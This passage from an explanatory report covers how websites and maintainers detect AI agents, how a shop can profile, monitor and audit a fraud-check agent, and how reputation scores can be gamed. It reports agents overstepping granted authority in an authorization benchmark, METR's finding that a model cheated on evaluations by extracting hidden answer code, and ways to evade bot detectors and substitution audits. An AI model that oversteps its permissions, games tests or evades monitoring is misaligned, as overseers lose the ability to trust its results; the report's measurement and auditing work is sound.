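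The perfect score does not rule out false alarms for human visitors. A fifth of 546 trials is about 109, and finding no errors in 109 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%, or 270 people on a website with 10,000 human visitors. The trials were also not fully independent, since each student contributed several. All the participants were undergraduates. Someone who moves through a page with the keyboard because of a tremor produces little mouse movement, and someone who uses a password manager fills in fields without typing.

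Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot protection. With both of its controls for AI bots switched on, Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, while the classifier detected all seven agents. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers, but those companies' agents still finished the tasks.

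The comparison shows that a website owner who switches on these controls can still have agents on the site without knowing it. However, it does not compare the two detectors fairly, because the classifier was trained on these seven agents on the same website, while Cloudflare's controls are aimed mainly at crawlers, search bots and assistants that fetch pages. The researchers also did not test Cloudflare's paid protection. Their classifier has no class for unfamiliar agents, so it would label any other agent as one of the seven or as a human.

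### Traces of the automation software

A browsing agent consists of a model that decides what to do and a program that carries it out in the browser. Either part can leave traces, so the jumping pointer may come from the program and have little to do with AI.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested conventional detectors, which sort visitors into people and bots, on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. A neural network classified 39.1% of the sessions as human, and two other types of model did so for 34.5% and 30.0%. A fourth type classified none as human. After the researchers added a separate class for agents and retrained the models, the models recognised every agent session in all 30 runs.

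Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a program that does not produce the stream of small pointer and wheel movements that a physical mouse does. This difference was the signal that mattered, not the rhythm the researchers had expected, in which an agent pauses while the model thinks and then acts in a burst. The detectors still found every agent session when the agent replayed recorded human cursor paths.

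A detector found every agent using only two measurements, how often mouse events occurred and how often the pointer jumped straight to a click. Of the sessions it flagged, 99.4% were agents. Recall alone is a weak measure of a detector, because one that labels every visitor an agent also catches every agent. The search found such a detector, which used a single measurement and had a precision of 33%, the share of agents in the test.

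A detector like this recognises Playwright rather than AI. Programmers also use Playwright to run fixed test scripts, which may leave the same traces without a model. The experiment cannot show whether they do, because its bots were simulated from assumed distributions. The human data come from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, whereas Claude filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so some of the measured difference may come from the tasks.

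Kang and colleagues recorded 30 people and 30 runs each of six agents and three traditional crawlers. Besides clicks and typing, they measured the timing of requests, the opening exchange of the encrypted connection (TLS), and the *headers*, the technical details that a browser sends with each request.

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 76.7% |
| Headers | 82.0% |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% |
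| Behaviour on the page | 100% |

In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers contained combinations that no real browser would send. The order in which agents offered encryption methods split them into two groups, but this probably reflected the processor of the machine they ran on rather than the agent itself. The connections and headers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were so alike that the classifier never identified Gemini from either.

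Two features of the experiment may have made its 100% result easier to reach. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last scenario in all 30 runs, and the behavioural features include which pages a visitor opened. To protect their privacy, the human participants used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that setup rather than human connections in general. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the classifier on later versions of the agents.

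The model does leave traces of its own. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website that already knows its visitor is an agent could identify the model behind it. They ran 14 models through the same *harness*, the program that connects a model to the browser, and had them look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. Their classifier, using only clicks, scrolling and timing, achieved an F1 score of 96% for the model it recognised best and 45% for the one it recognised worst, compared with about 7% for guessing.

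These fingerprints depended on both the model and the harness. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on another did little better than chance, and training on both brought the average score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. It was harder to tell whether a model was one of the 14 at all, and for one model the results were worse than guessing on three of the four sets of tasks. Identifying models also carries a risk for users, because the operator of a malicious website can identify the visiting model and choose an attack that works on it.

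Developers can also make agents behave more like people, either on purpose or as a side effect of other improvements. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint already varied while they were collecting data. A website that relies on a detector has to keep retraining it and measure its errors again after each retraining.

### Commits without a signature

Mouse movements can't help detect AI use in written work, since the reader receives only the result. Software projects are a good place to test detection from the result alone, because some coding agents sign their commits. Researchers can remove the signatures and see whether a detector still identifies the agents' work.

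Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public projects. They used the signatures of five coding agents to label commits, removed these signatures and other traces of the tools' names from the text, and tested detectors on projects that had played no part in training. They report the results mainly as an *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It has a simple meaning. If someone draws one agent commit and one human commit at random, the AUC is the probability that the detector gives the agent commit the higher score, with ties counting half:

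AUC = P(*s*ₐ > *s*ₕ) + ½ P(*s*ₐ = *s*ₕ)

Here *s*ₐ is the score of the agent commit and *s*ₕ is the score of the human commit. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859 using little more than word counts. It relied mostly on the commit message, and scored 0.716 with the code alone. Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words in a typical project, against 10 for human ones. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600, because the detector had mainly learned that Claude Code writes at length. Length is also becoming a weaker clue, since people's commit messages have grown longer since coding agents appeared.

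OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits after seeing 16 labelled examples, so it did not solve the problem.

### The base rate in 10,000 commits

AUC does not account for the *base rate*, the share of agent commits among all commits, so an AUC of 0.859 does not mean that 86% of flagged commits come from agents. The base rate in the test data was 5.9%. At the cut-off the researchers chose on separate data, the best detector had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332. The following table applies these figures to 10,000 commits with the same mix.

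| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent signature (removed before the test) | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| No known signature, labelled human | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 293 of the 590 agent commits (49.7%). These make up 33.2% of everything it flags, so it must flag 883 commits in total. The other 590 flagged commits are labelled "human", and the match with the number of agent commits is a coincidence.

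The detector flags just 6.3% of the commits labelled human, which sounds harmless. But there are 16 times as many of them as agent commits, so they still account for two thirds of the flags. In general, if π is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Precision can therefore rise without any improvement in the detector. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its precision for Claude Code later rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, while Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The detector was no better at distinguishing Claude Code's commits from others, and its recall never exceeded 9.1%.

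Some of the 590 apparent false alarms may be correct flags. "Human" here means only that a commit has no known AI signature and does not come from a known bot, so an agent's commit with the signature switched off is also labelled human. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of the 590 were such commits. Then 411 of the 883 flags would be correct, and the precision would be 47%. Unsigned agent commits may also be among the 8,820 that the detector did not flag, in which case it misses more than the table shows.

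There is some evidence that detectors find unsigned agent work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found traces of an agent in 5.0% of supposedly human pull requests, then removed these traces and had a classifier score the pull requests. Of those rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39.1% had originally contained traces, and the classifier had identified them by style alone. Nobody knows whether the classifier was wrong about the remaining 60.9%.

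Detectors also perform poorly on agents they were not trained on. In another experiment, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent out of the training data at a time. When they left out Claude Code, the word-count detector's AUC for its commits was 0.524, barely better than guessing. A different detector, which relied more on message length and the size of the change, reached 0.702, but with a cut-off chosen for the agents in its training data, it flagged only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The scores for Cursor, Devin and Google Jules were much higher, but they are based on few commits.

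Even a familiar agent can become harder to detect. A detector trained in June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July. With no change to the detector, the AUC fell to 0.61 by May 2026 and rose to 0.78 in August. In the months when the AUC was low, fewer of Copilot's commits contained lines from its standard template, such as "Initial plan".

### Higher scores under easier conditions

Two studies of pull requests report much better results. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) identified coding agents with an F1 score of 97.2%. All 33,580 pull requests in the test came from five known agents, so the classifier only had to choose among them. It would have attributed a pull request from a person or an unfamiliar agent to one of those five.

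The average also obscures the classifier's weakest result, because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex supplied 64.9% of them and Claude Code 1.4%. For Claude Code, the F1 score was 0.67, and the classifier missed 43% of the pull requests.

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb did compare agents with people and reached an F1 score of 0.89. Text alone gave 0.85, or 0.81 on projects not used in training. But the test sets contained equal numbers of AI and human pull requests. If precision and recall were both 0.89 in such a set, the false-alarm rate would be 11%. At a base rate of 5.9%, the formula above would then give a precision of 34%, almost the same as for the commits. This is only an illustration, since the base rate for pull requests may be different, but it suggests that much of the gap between the studies comes from the mix of cases rather than from a better detector.

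The two studies also disagree about what marks an agent's style. The January study described Codex as writing detailed commit messages of several lines, but *AgenTag* found that its messages had a median length of 35 characters. The January analysis showed that the number of lines was important for recognising Codex, but not whether Codex wrote more lines or fewer. Signature lines also made other agents' messages look longer. A maintainer who followed the January description would have looked for long messages and suspected the wrong people.

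### People who pose as agents

The opposite error is mistaking a person for an AI. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is meant for AI agents, and people are only supposed to read it. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or turn against humanity soon attracted worldwide attention. The security firm Wiz then found that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and that a person could post there by sending a simple request.

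In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used timing to tell human from AI posts on Moltbook. Many agents there ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals too. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Hypothetical gaps of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 hours give about 0.02, while gaps of 1, 9 and 2 hours give about 0.9. More accounts posted irregularly than regularly, and none of the famous episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

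An irregular posting rhythm can suggest that a person intervened, but not how much. The owner may have dictated every word, or may only have told the agent to post at that moment and left the wording to it.

People who posed as agents on Moltbook mostly stood to gain attention. In a business, someone might do it to avoid blame. The customer in claim 7731 could say that his AI assistant had filled in the form and made a mistake about the parcel. If a detector found ordinary human typing, the shop would have a reason to doubt him, but he could have typed what his assistant had told him. The shop would do better to ask for the assistant's records.

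### Acting on a detector's result

A detector can help people with limited reviewing time decide where to look first. If maintainers reviewed the 1% of commits that Horikawa and colleagues' main detector scored highest, about 32 of every 100 would be agent commits, compared with about 6 in a random selection. They would find only 5% of all agent commits this way, so the method would be useless for enforcing a ban.

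A flag can also justify asking the person involved. A maintainer may ask which tools a contributor used, and the shop may ask a customer whether an assistant filled in the form. Asking everyone is fairer, because then nobody has to feel accused. The record should keep both the answer and the detector's result. An entry for a claim could read "undeclared agent suspected, detector version 4, score 0.91; customer says he typed it himself" (again invented). If the software wrote "AI agent" instead, a later reader would mistake a guess for a fact.

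A flag is not enough evidence to accuse a contributor of using AI. Because only 33% of flags are correct according to the labels, a maintainer who accused every flagged contributor would be wrong about two times out of three. The accused would have little defence, because there is hardly any way to prove that they did not use AI. More than 240 users endorsed the comment that the open-source media player's maintainer made when closing the disputed pull request, although the record contained no proof that an agent had written the pull request.

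False alarms also affect some people more than others. A commit detector that reacts to long messages will most often flag contributors who explain their changes carefully, and they may respond by explaining less. Websites may also wrongly flag people who navigate by keyboard or dictate their text, often because of a disability. If the shop blocked every visitor whose pointer did not move, it could shut out customers who cannot use the page any other way.

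The response should therefore do very little harm to an innocent person. An extra confirmation before a large refund takes a customer a few seconds, but a closed account may prevent him from getting money he is owed. Knowing whether an agent typed the claim also does not establish whether the parcel arrived, so the shop needs the carrier's delivery record to decide on the 4,800 euros.

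## Building a behavioural profile and keeping it current

The log shows that version 5.1 of the fraud-check agent rated claim 7731 as low risk. Before relying on the agent's next rating, the shop needs to know how often the agent is right, on which claims, and how much its errors cost. A behavioural profile collects these measurements, though each can be misleading.

| Measure | How the shop counts it | How it misleads |
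|---|---|---|
| Success by type of task | correct ratings as a share of all ratings, for each kind of claim | An agent that gets only easy claims looks better than it is |
| Severity of errors | money lost per error, with the largest losses listed one by one | A period without a large loss may be luck |
| Overrides and reversals | ratings that a person rejected or the shop later corrected | The count drops when people stop checking |
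| Actions outside the granted scope | files, tools or payments beyond the agent's authority | An agent that attempts little rarely oversteps |
| Consistency | agreement between repeated ratings of the same claim | An agent that always makes the same mistake is perfectly consistent |
| Cost | fees plus staff time for checks and repairs | An agent that gives up early is cheap |
| Incidents per unit of exposure | serious errors per 1,000 claims and per 100,000 euros paid | A count without the denominator makes the busiest agent look worst |

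### Easy cases and unchecked work

Suppose the fraud-check agent judges 97% of claims correctly when the parcel has a tracking record and 77% when it has none. (All figures for the shop in this section are invented.) If 15% of claims lack a tracking record, its overall accuracy is 94%. If the carrier's tracking breaks down and that share rises to 65%, its overall accuracy falls to 84%, although the agent hasn't changed.

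Two agents with different claims are equally hard to compare, because the one that seems better overall may only suit the claims it happened to get. The shop should compare them on the same claims, or at least on the same kinds of claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a 2026 review, points to variance component analysis, which separates how much of the variation in results comes from the agent, the task, and the combination of the two.

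The shop can also count only the errors it finds. If the agent wrongly rates a false claim as low risk, the shop pays and may never find out. If the agent wrongly rates an honest claim as high risk, the customer may give up. If the agent made 60 errors in 1,000 claims and the shop found only half of them, the true success rate of 94% would appear to be 97%.

Overrides don't solve this when the reviewer approves claims out of habit. Tomas's rejection rate fell to 0.4% while he was missing nine in ten planted false claims. The shop needs someone to investigate a random sample of claims every month, including claims the agent rated high risk.

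A clean record is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims it covers. After *n* claims without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 6% after 50 claims.

### Reliability over repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups: consistency; robustness to reworded instructions and faulty tools; predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results; and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where agents can issue refunds and change bookings. Each model did every task five times.

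The formula for consistency of outcome is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One always solves the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth, so *C* = 1. The other solves every task in four runs out of five, so *C* = 0.36. A client can work around the first agent's weakness by giving the fifth task to a person, but has no such option with the second.

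Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when given reworded instructions. On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

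The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one with severe violations in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, as the example shows, so a profile should list severe violations individually.

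The study covered two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and relied on a language model to judge violations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. On the full set, many agents looked more overconfident, because a faulty answer key can mark a confident correct answer as wrong. The shop would make a similar mistake if it treated every undisputed claim as honest.

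### Success within the granted scope

An agent can complete a task by using data or tools that its principal never allowed. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks to measure this. Each has a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut. In one, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and could improve it by searching a manager's mailbox. Three of the 13 models they tested show why success and overstepping belong in the same measurement:

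| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs that overstepped | Runs that completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Claude ranks above Ministral on completed tasks alone. Llama overstepped least, but mainly because it got so little done. A client should ask for the measure in the last column.

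In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded within the limits, so most of the overstepping was avoidable. A task normally entered the benchmark only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so the percentages do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work. People who checked 20 of the tasks also found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

### What a model update does to the record

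Suppose version 5.1 of the fraud-check agent rated 1,000 claims between 200 and 1,000 euros, the range the assistant pays without asking Tomas, and got 940 right. The contractor then replaces the model and releases version 5.2, which gets 42 of the next 50 right. The agent's lifetime accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.5% (982 out of 1,050), a change few people would notice, but version 5.2's own accuracy is 84%.

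Fifty claims are a small sample, so the 84% needs an interval. Wilson's formula suits small samples. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of claims and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval runs from about 71% to 92% for 42 out of 50, and from 92% to 95% for 940 out of 1,000. If the true rate were still 94%, eight or more errors in 50 claims would happen only about 1% of the time. The shop should have people check claims of this size for now, and find out whether the mix of claims changed at the same time as the model.

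The shop can keep the profile current in several ways. The table assumes that errors were spread evenly within each version.

| Method | Rate after the 50 new claims | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average | 93.5% | large sample | hides recent changes |
| Rolling window of the last 200 claims | 91.5% | works without version numbers | mixes both versions until 200 new claims have arrived |
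| Discounting, with a claim's weight halving for every 50 newer ones | 89.0% | reacts faster and has no sudden cut-off | still mixes versions, and readers can't easily see the sample size |
| Restart at each version | 84.0% | measures only the current version | small sample at first |

Restarting the profile is the best choice after a known change of model, as long as the old results stay visible next to the new ones. Otherwise a contractor could get rid of a bad record by releasing a new version. A rolling window is still useful within a version, because people who make false claims also change their methods. A profile entry might read "version 5.2, claims of 200 to 1,000 euros, 1 to 9 October, 42 of 50 correct, all checked against carrier records".

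A contractor who releases a new version every week may never collect enough claims for any one version. The shop then has to test each version on old claims before relying on it.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Version numbers help only if the contractor knows about the change and reports it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from a simulation and does not show how fast deployed agents change.

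The shop can look for changes in its own results with a running total called CUSUM, a standard method in factory quality control. For the fraud-check agent, with *e* = 1 for an error and 0 for a correct rating, the rule could be

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ − 0.1)

Every error raises the total by 0.9 and every correct rating lowers it by 0.1. At the old error rate of 6%, the total keeps falling back towards zero. After eight errors in 50 claims, the total would be at least 3. The shop can replay its old claims to find an alarm level that version 5.1 would rarely have reached. This method needs few resources, but it reacts late because the shop may need two weeks to learn that a rating was wrong.

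*Fixed probes*, which are old claims with known outcomes that the shop resubmits at regular intervals, give an answer on the day of the update. Kaplan describes how to calibrate such a test. Like the test for identity drift, his method starts with two runs of an unchanged model. He then trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers to see how large a change the test would catch. The smallest change that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, so halving that change takes four times as many claims. If the old rate is 94%, 50 probe claims will reliably reveal a fall of about 9 percentage points, and 200 claims a fall of about 5.

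Kaplan's results also show how a probe can miss a real change. He measured how often a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, turned down resources or powers it did not need. After training on data that was 75% harmful, the model showed no detectable change when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the same model trained only on correct advice. In a preliminary run, individual traits changed but the overall score across seven traits did not.

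The study covers two small models and drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the contractor's model. Still, the probes should run under the same settings as the live agent, and the profile should record those settings, since this takes little effort. If the contractor shortens the model's reasoning to save money, it should assign a new version number.

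Researchers have also monitored commercial models from outside. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers offer a model. They compared the averages of each 24 readings with those of the next 24. They counted a difference as a change only if it was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's usual level.

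They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. No provider confirmed any of them, and of those they contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway return these probabilities.

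A second method, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the model's output text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next words. On these prompts, at the least random setting, a tiny change in the model can visibly change the mix of answers. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

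An alarm from either method shows that something changed, but not whether the agent got worse at rating claims. The cause may also be a fault. The same paper mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The contractor should respond to an alarm by running the full set of probe claims.

### Checking which model answers

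The contractor rents its model and may itself get something other than what it pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider might, intentionally or not, serve a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a further-trained variant or a different model altogether.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) failed a test that compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

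Zhang and colleagues say that a match with a different model is evidence of a swap but not proof, and that passing once does not rule out a swap on later requests. Their results do not cover the other 14 services or ordinary providers.

A provider can also use a different model for only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this "dilution". Suppose a cheaper model with an 84% success rate handled a tenth of the fraud checks. The overall rate would fall from 94% to 93%, and the shop would need about 4,400 claims to detect the drop reliably from its results.

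*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that uses only 200 requests to check whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it promised. The auditor runs a copy of the promised model and measures how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers' choices of settings, such as more random wording or a hidden system prompt, tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that stand out. The audit therefore corrects for the common shift and counts the outliers.

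At each of the 26 endpoints that the company classed as honest, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers were replaced, it caught the substitution in at least 69% of simulated audits in 13 of 16 test settings. Even with 400 requests, it did not detect an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform standing in for the current one under ordinary user settings. At the honest endpoint with the highest false alarm rate, twelve independent monthly audits would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the contractor should repeat an audit before accusing its supplier.

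This method requires public model weights and the model's own text, but the shop receives only "low risk" or "high risk". *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside users typically see only a fixed interface and cannot control the prompts or settings. The contractor therefore has to audit its supplier and pass the results to the shop. Style checks don't rule out deliberate deception, since *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

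### Tests, real use and the scoring rule

Probe claims differ from live ones because the shop has already closed them. Their files are tidy and may contain the answer. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaplan looked for this effect and found no sign of it in his results, but could not rule it out.

The nonprofit METR (2026) encountered a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks to estimate their *50% time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

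| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They all come from the same test of the same model, so quoting one without its counting rule could make the model look 20 times better or worse. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale with the fraud-check agent. Suppose it gets 84 of 100 probe claims right, but in 20 of those 84 it read a note that a clerk had added after the investigation. Its success rate is 64% if the shop counts those 20 as failures, 80% if it leaves them out, and 84% if it counts them as successes. The 84% is useless for predicting live results, because live claims come without the note.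 The profile has to state which rule the shop used, and the shop should choose it before seeing the results.

### Who should measure

The contractor has the most data. It sees the claims of all its clients, knows when the model changes and can rerun old cases. But it earns more when the figures look good, and it can choose the period, claims and scoring rule behind them. The shop bears the loss, so it has a reason to look for errors, and it knows whether the parcel arrived. But it sees only its own claims, and in a dispute over 4,800 euros a bad result for the agent would help its case.

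An independent evaluator has no stake in the refund but needs the contractor's cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same terms.

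Chan and colleagues propose certificates for claims about an agent's behaviour and properties. Others could verify these certificates, and an issuer could revoke them. A certificate for version 5.1 of an agent should lapse when version 5.2 replaces it.

For the fraud-check agent, the shop should determine which ratings were right, because it has the delivery records. The contractor should report every change of model or settings and hand over its raw results. An evaluator can keep the probe claims secret and replace some regularly, since a contractor who knew them could tune the agent to pass. The shop should write the evaluator's access and right to publish into the service contract before the first test, while the contractor still wants the business.

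## Computing a reputation score and protecting it from false reviews

Suppose a second shop wants to hire the contractor. It has never used the fraud-check agent, so it hasn't built its own profile of the agent and must rely on a reputation score based on earlier clients' reports. The score is only as reliable as those reports, and the contractor has a motive to write some of them itself.

### The beta formula

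Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that needs only two counts. If an agent has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the probabilities of the different rates form a beta distribution, and the score is its average. An agent without a record scores 0.5. One success raises the score only to 0.667, because a single case is weak evidence.

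In the invented record from the previous section, version 5.1 of the fraud-check agent rated 940 of 1,000 claims correctly, and version 5.2 rated 42 of the next 50 correctly. The score depends heavily on how much the older cases count:

| Cases counted | *r* | *s* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,050 | 982 | 68 | 983/1,052 = 0.934 |
| only the last 50 | 42 | 8 | 43/52 = 0.827 |
| the last 50 in full, each older case at 5% | 89 | 11 | 90/102 = 0.882 |

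In the last row, the 940 older successes count as 47 and the 60 older errors as 3. The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a contractor could advertise 0.934 without stating anything false. Because the model changed between the two batches, 0.827 is the best guide to the next claim. The 5% weight is a compromise for a client who believes the old version's record is still somewhat relevant to the new one, and the formula does not determine whether 5% is the right weight.

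### Task type, sample size and date

An agent with 8 successes and no errors scores 0.9, and so does an agent with 899 successes and 99 errors. Under the formula's assumption, the true success rate has a 95% probability of lying between 66% and 99.7% for the first agent, and between 88% and 92% for the second. A client who sees only the score cannot tell a new agent with no errors so far from an established one that fails about one time in ten.

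The score should also be kept separately for each type of task. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a single overall score lets an agent earn a good reputation in one field and abuse it in another, and they propose a separate reputation for each topic. The contractor could exploit an overall score without any false reviews by having its agent rate thousands of 20-euro claims, which it rarely gets wrong. The formula would then give a wrong rating on a 4,800-euro claim no more weight than a wrong rating on a 20-euro one.

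A published score should come with the same details as an entry in the shop's profile, because without a date nobody can tell which version the score describes.

### EigenTrust

The beta formula gives every report the same weight, whether it comes from an established shop or from an account that someone opened this morning. EigenTrust weights raters by their own standing. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed it for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. It works as follows:

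1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their sum, so that every agent hands out exactly 1 in total, however many dealings it has had.
3. All agents start with equal trust. In each round, an agent's new trust is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's current trust.
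4. The rounds continue until the values stop changing.

If *c*ᵢⱼ is the rating that agent *i* gives agent *j*, the final trust values satisfy *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ. In an invented network of three agents, the ratings after step 2 could be these:

| Rater | Refund assistant | Fraud-check agent | Parcel-tracking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fraud-check agent | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
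| Parcel-tracking agent | 1 | 0 | – |
| **Final trust** | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The fraud-check agent and the parcel-tracking agent each receive ratings totalling 0.75. The fraud-check agent ranks higher because its ratings all come from the refund assistant, which has the highest standing. The final values always add up to 1, so they rank the agents but do not estimate how often any of them succeeds.

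Now suppose the contractor creates a fake agent, and the fraud-check agent and the fake rate only each other. Trust flows into the pair and never leaves, so after enough rounds the pair holds all of it. EigenTrust counters this by returning a fixed share of all trust each round to agents the network's founders chose as trustworthy. If 20% goes back to the refund assistant each round, the fraud-check agent ends up with 0.294 of the trust when it rates honestly and 0.397 when it uses the fake.

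The fraud-check agent would therefore still gain by cheating, but a hundred fake identities would help it no more than one, because they would share the same amount of trust. Fakes that no honest agent has rated, directly or through others, would get no trust. The method works best against outsiders who create many identities, and much less well against an agent that has already earned some trust.

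### Whether language-model agents act on reputation

A reputation can discourage bad behaviour only if other agents respond to it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* with RepuNet, a system in which language-model agents form opinions of themselves and each other from direct dealings and gossip, and decide whom to stay connected to. In simulated games where each agent could gain by exploiting the others, RepuNet kept cooperation from collapsing. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off the exploiters. The agents also preferred to share good news about others rather than bad news, which would inflate any score that relied on their reports.

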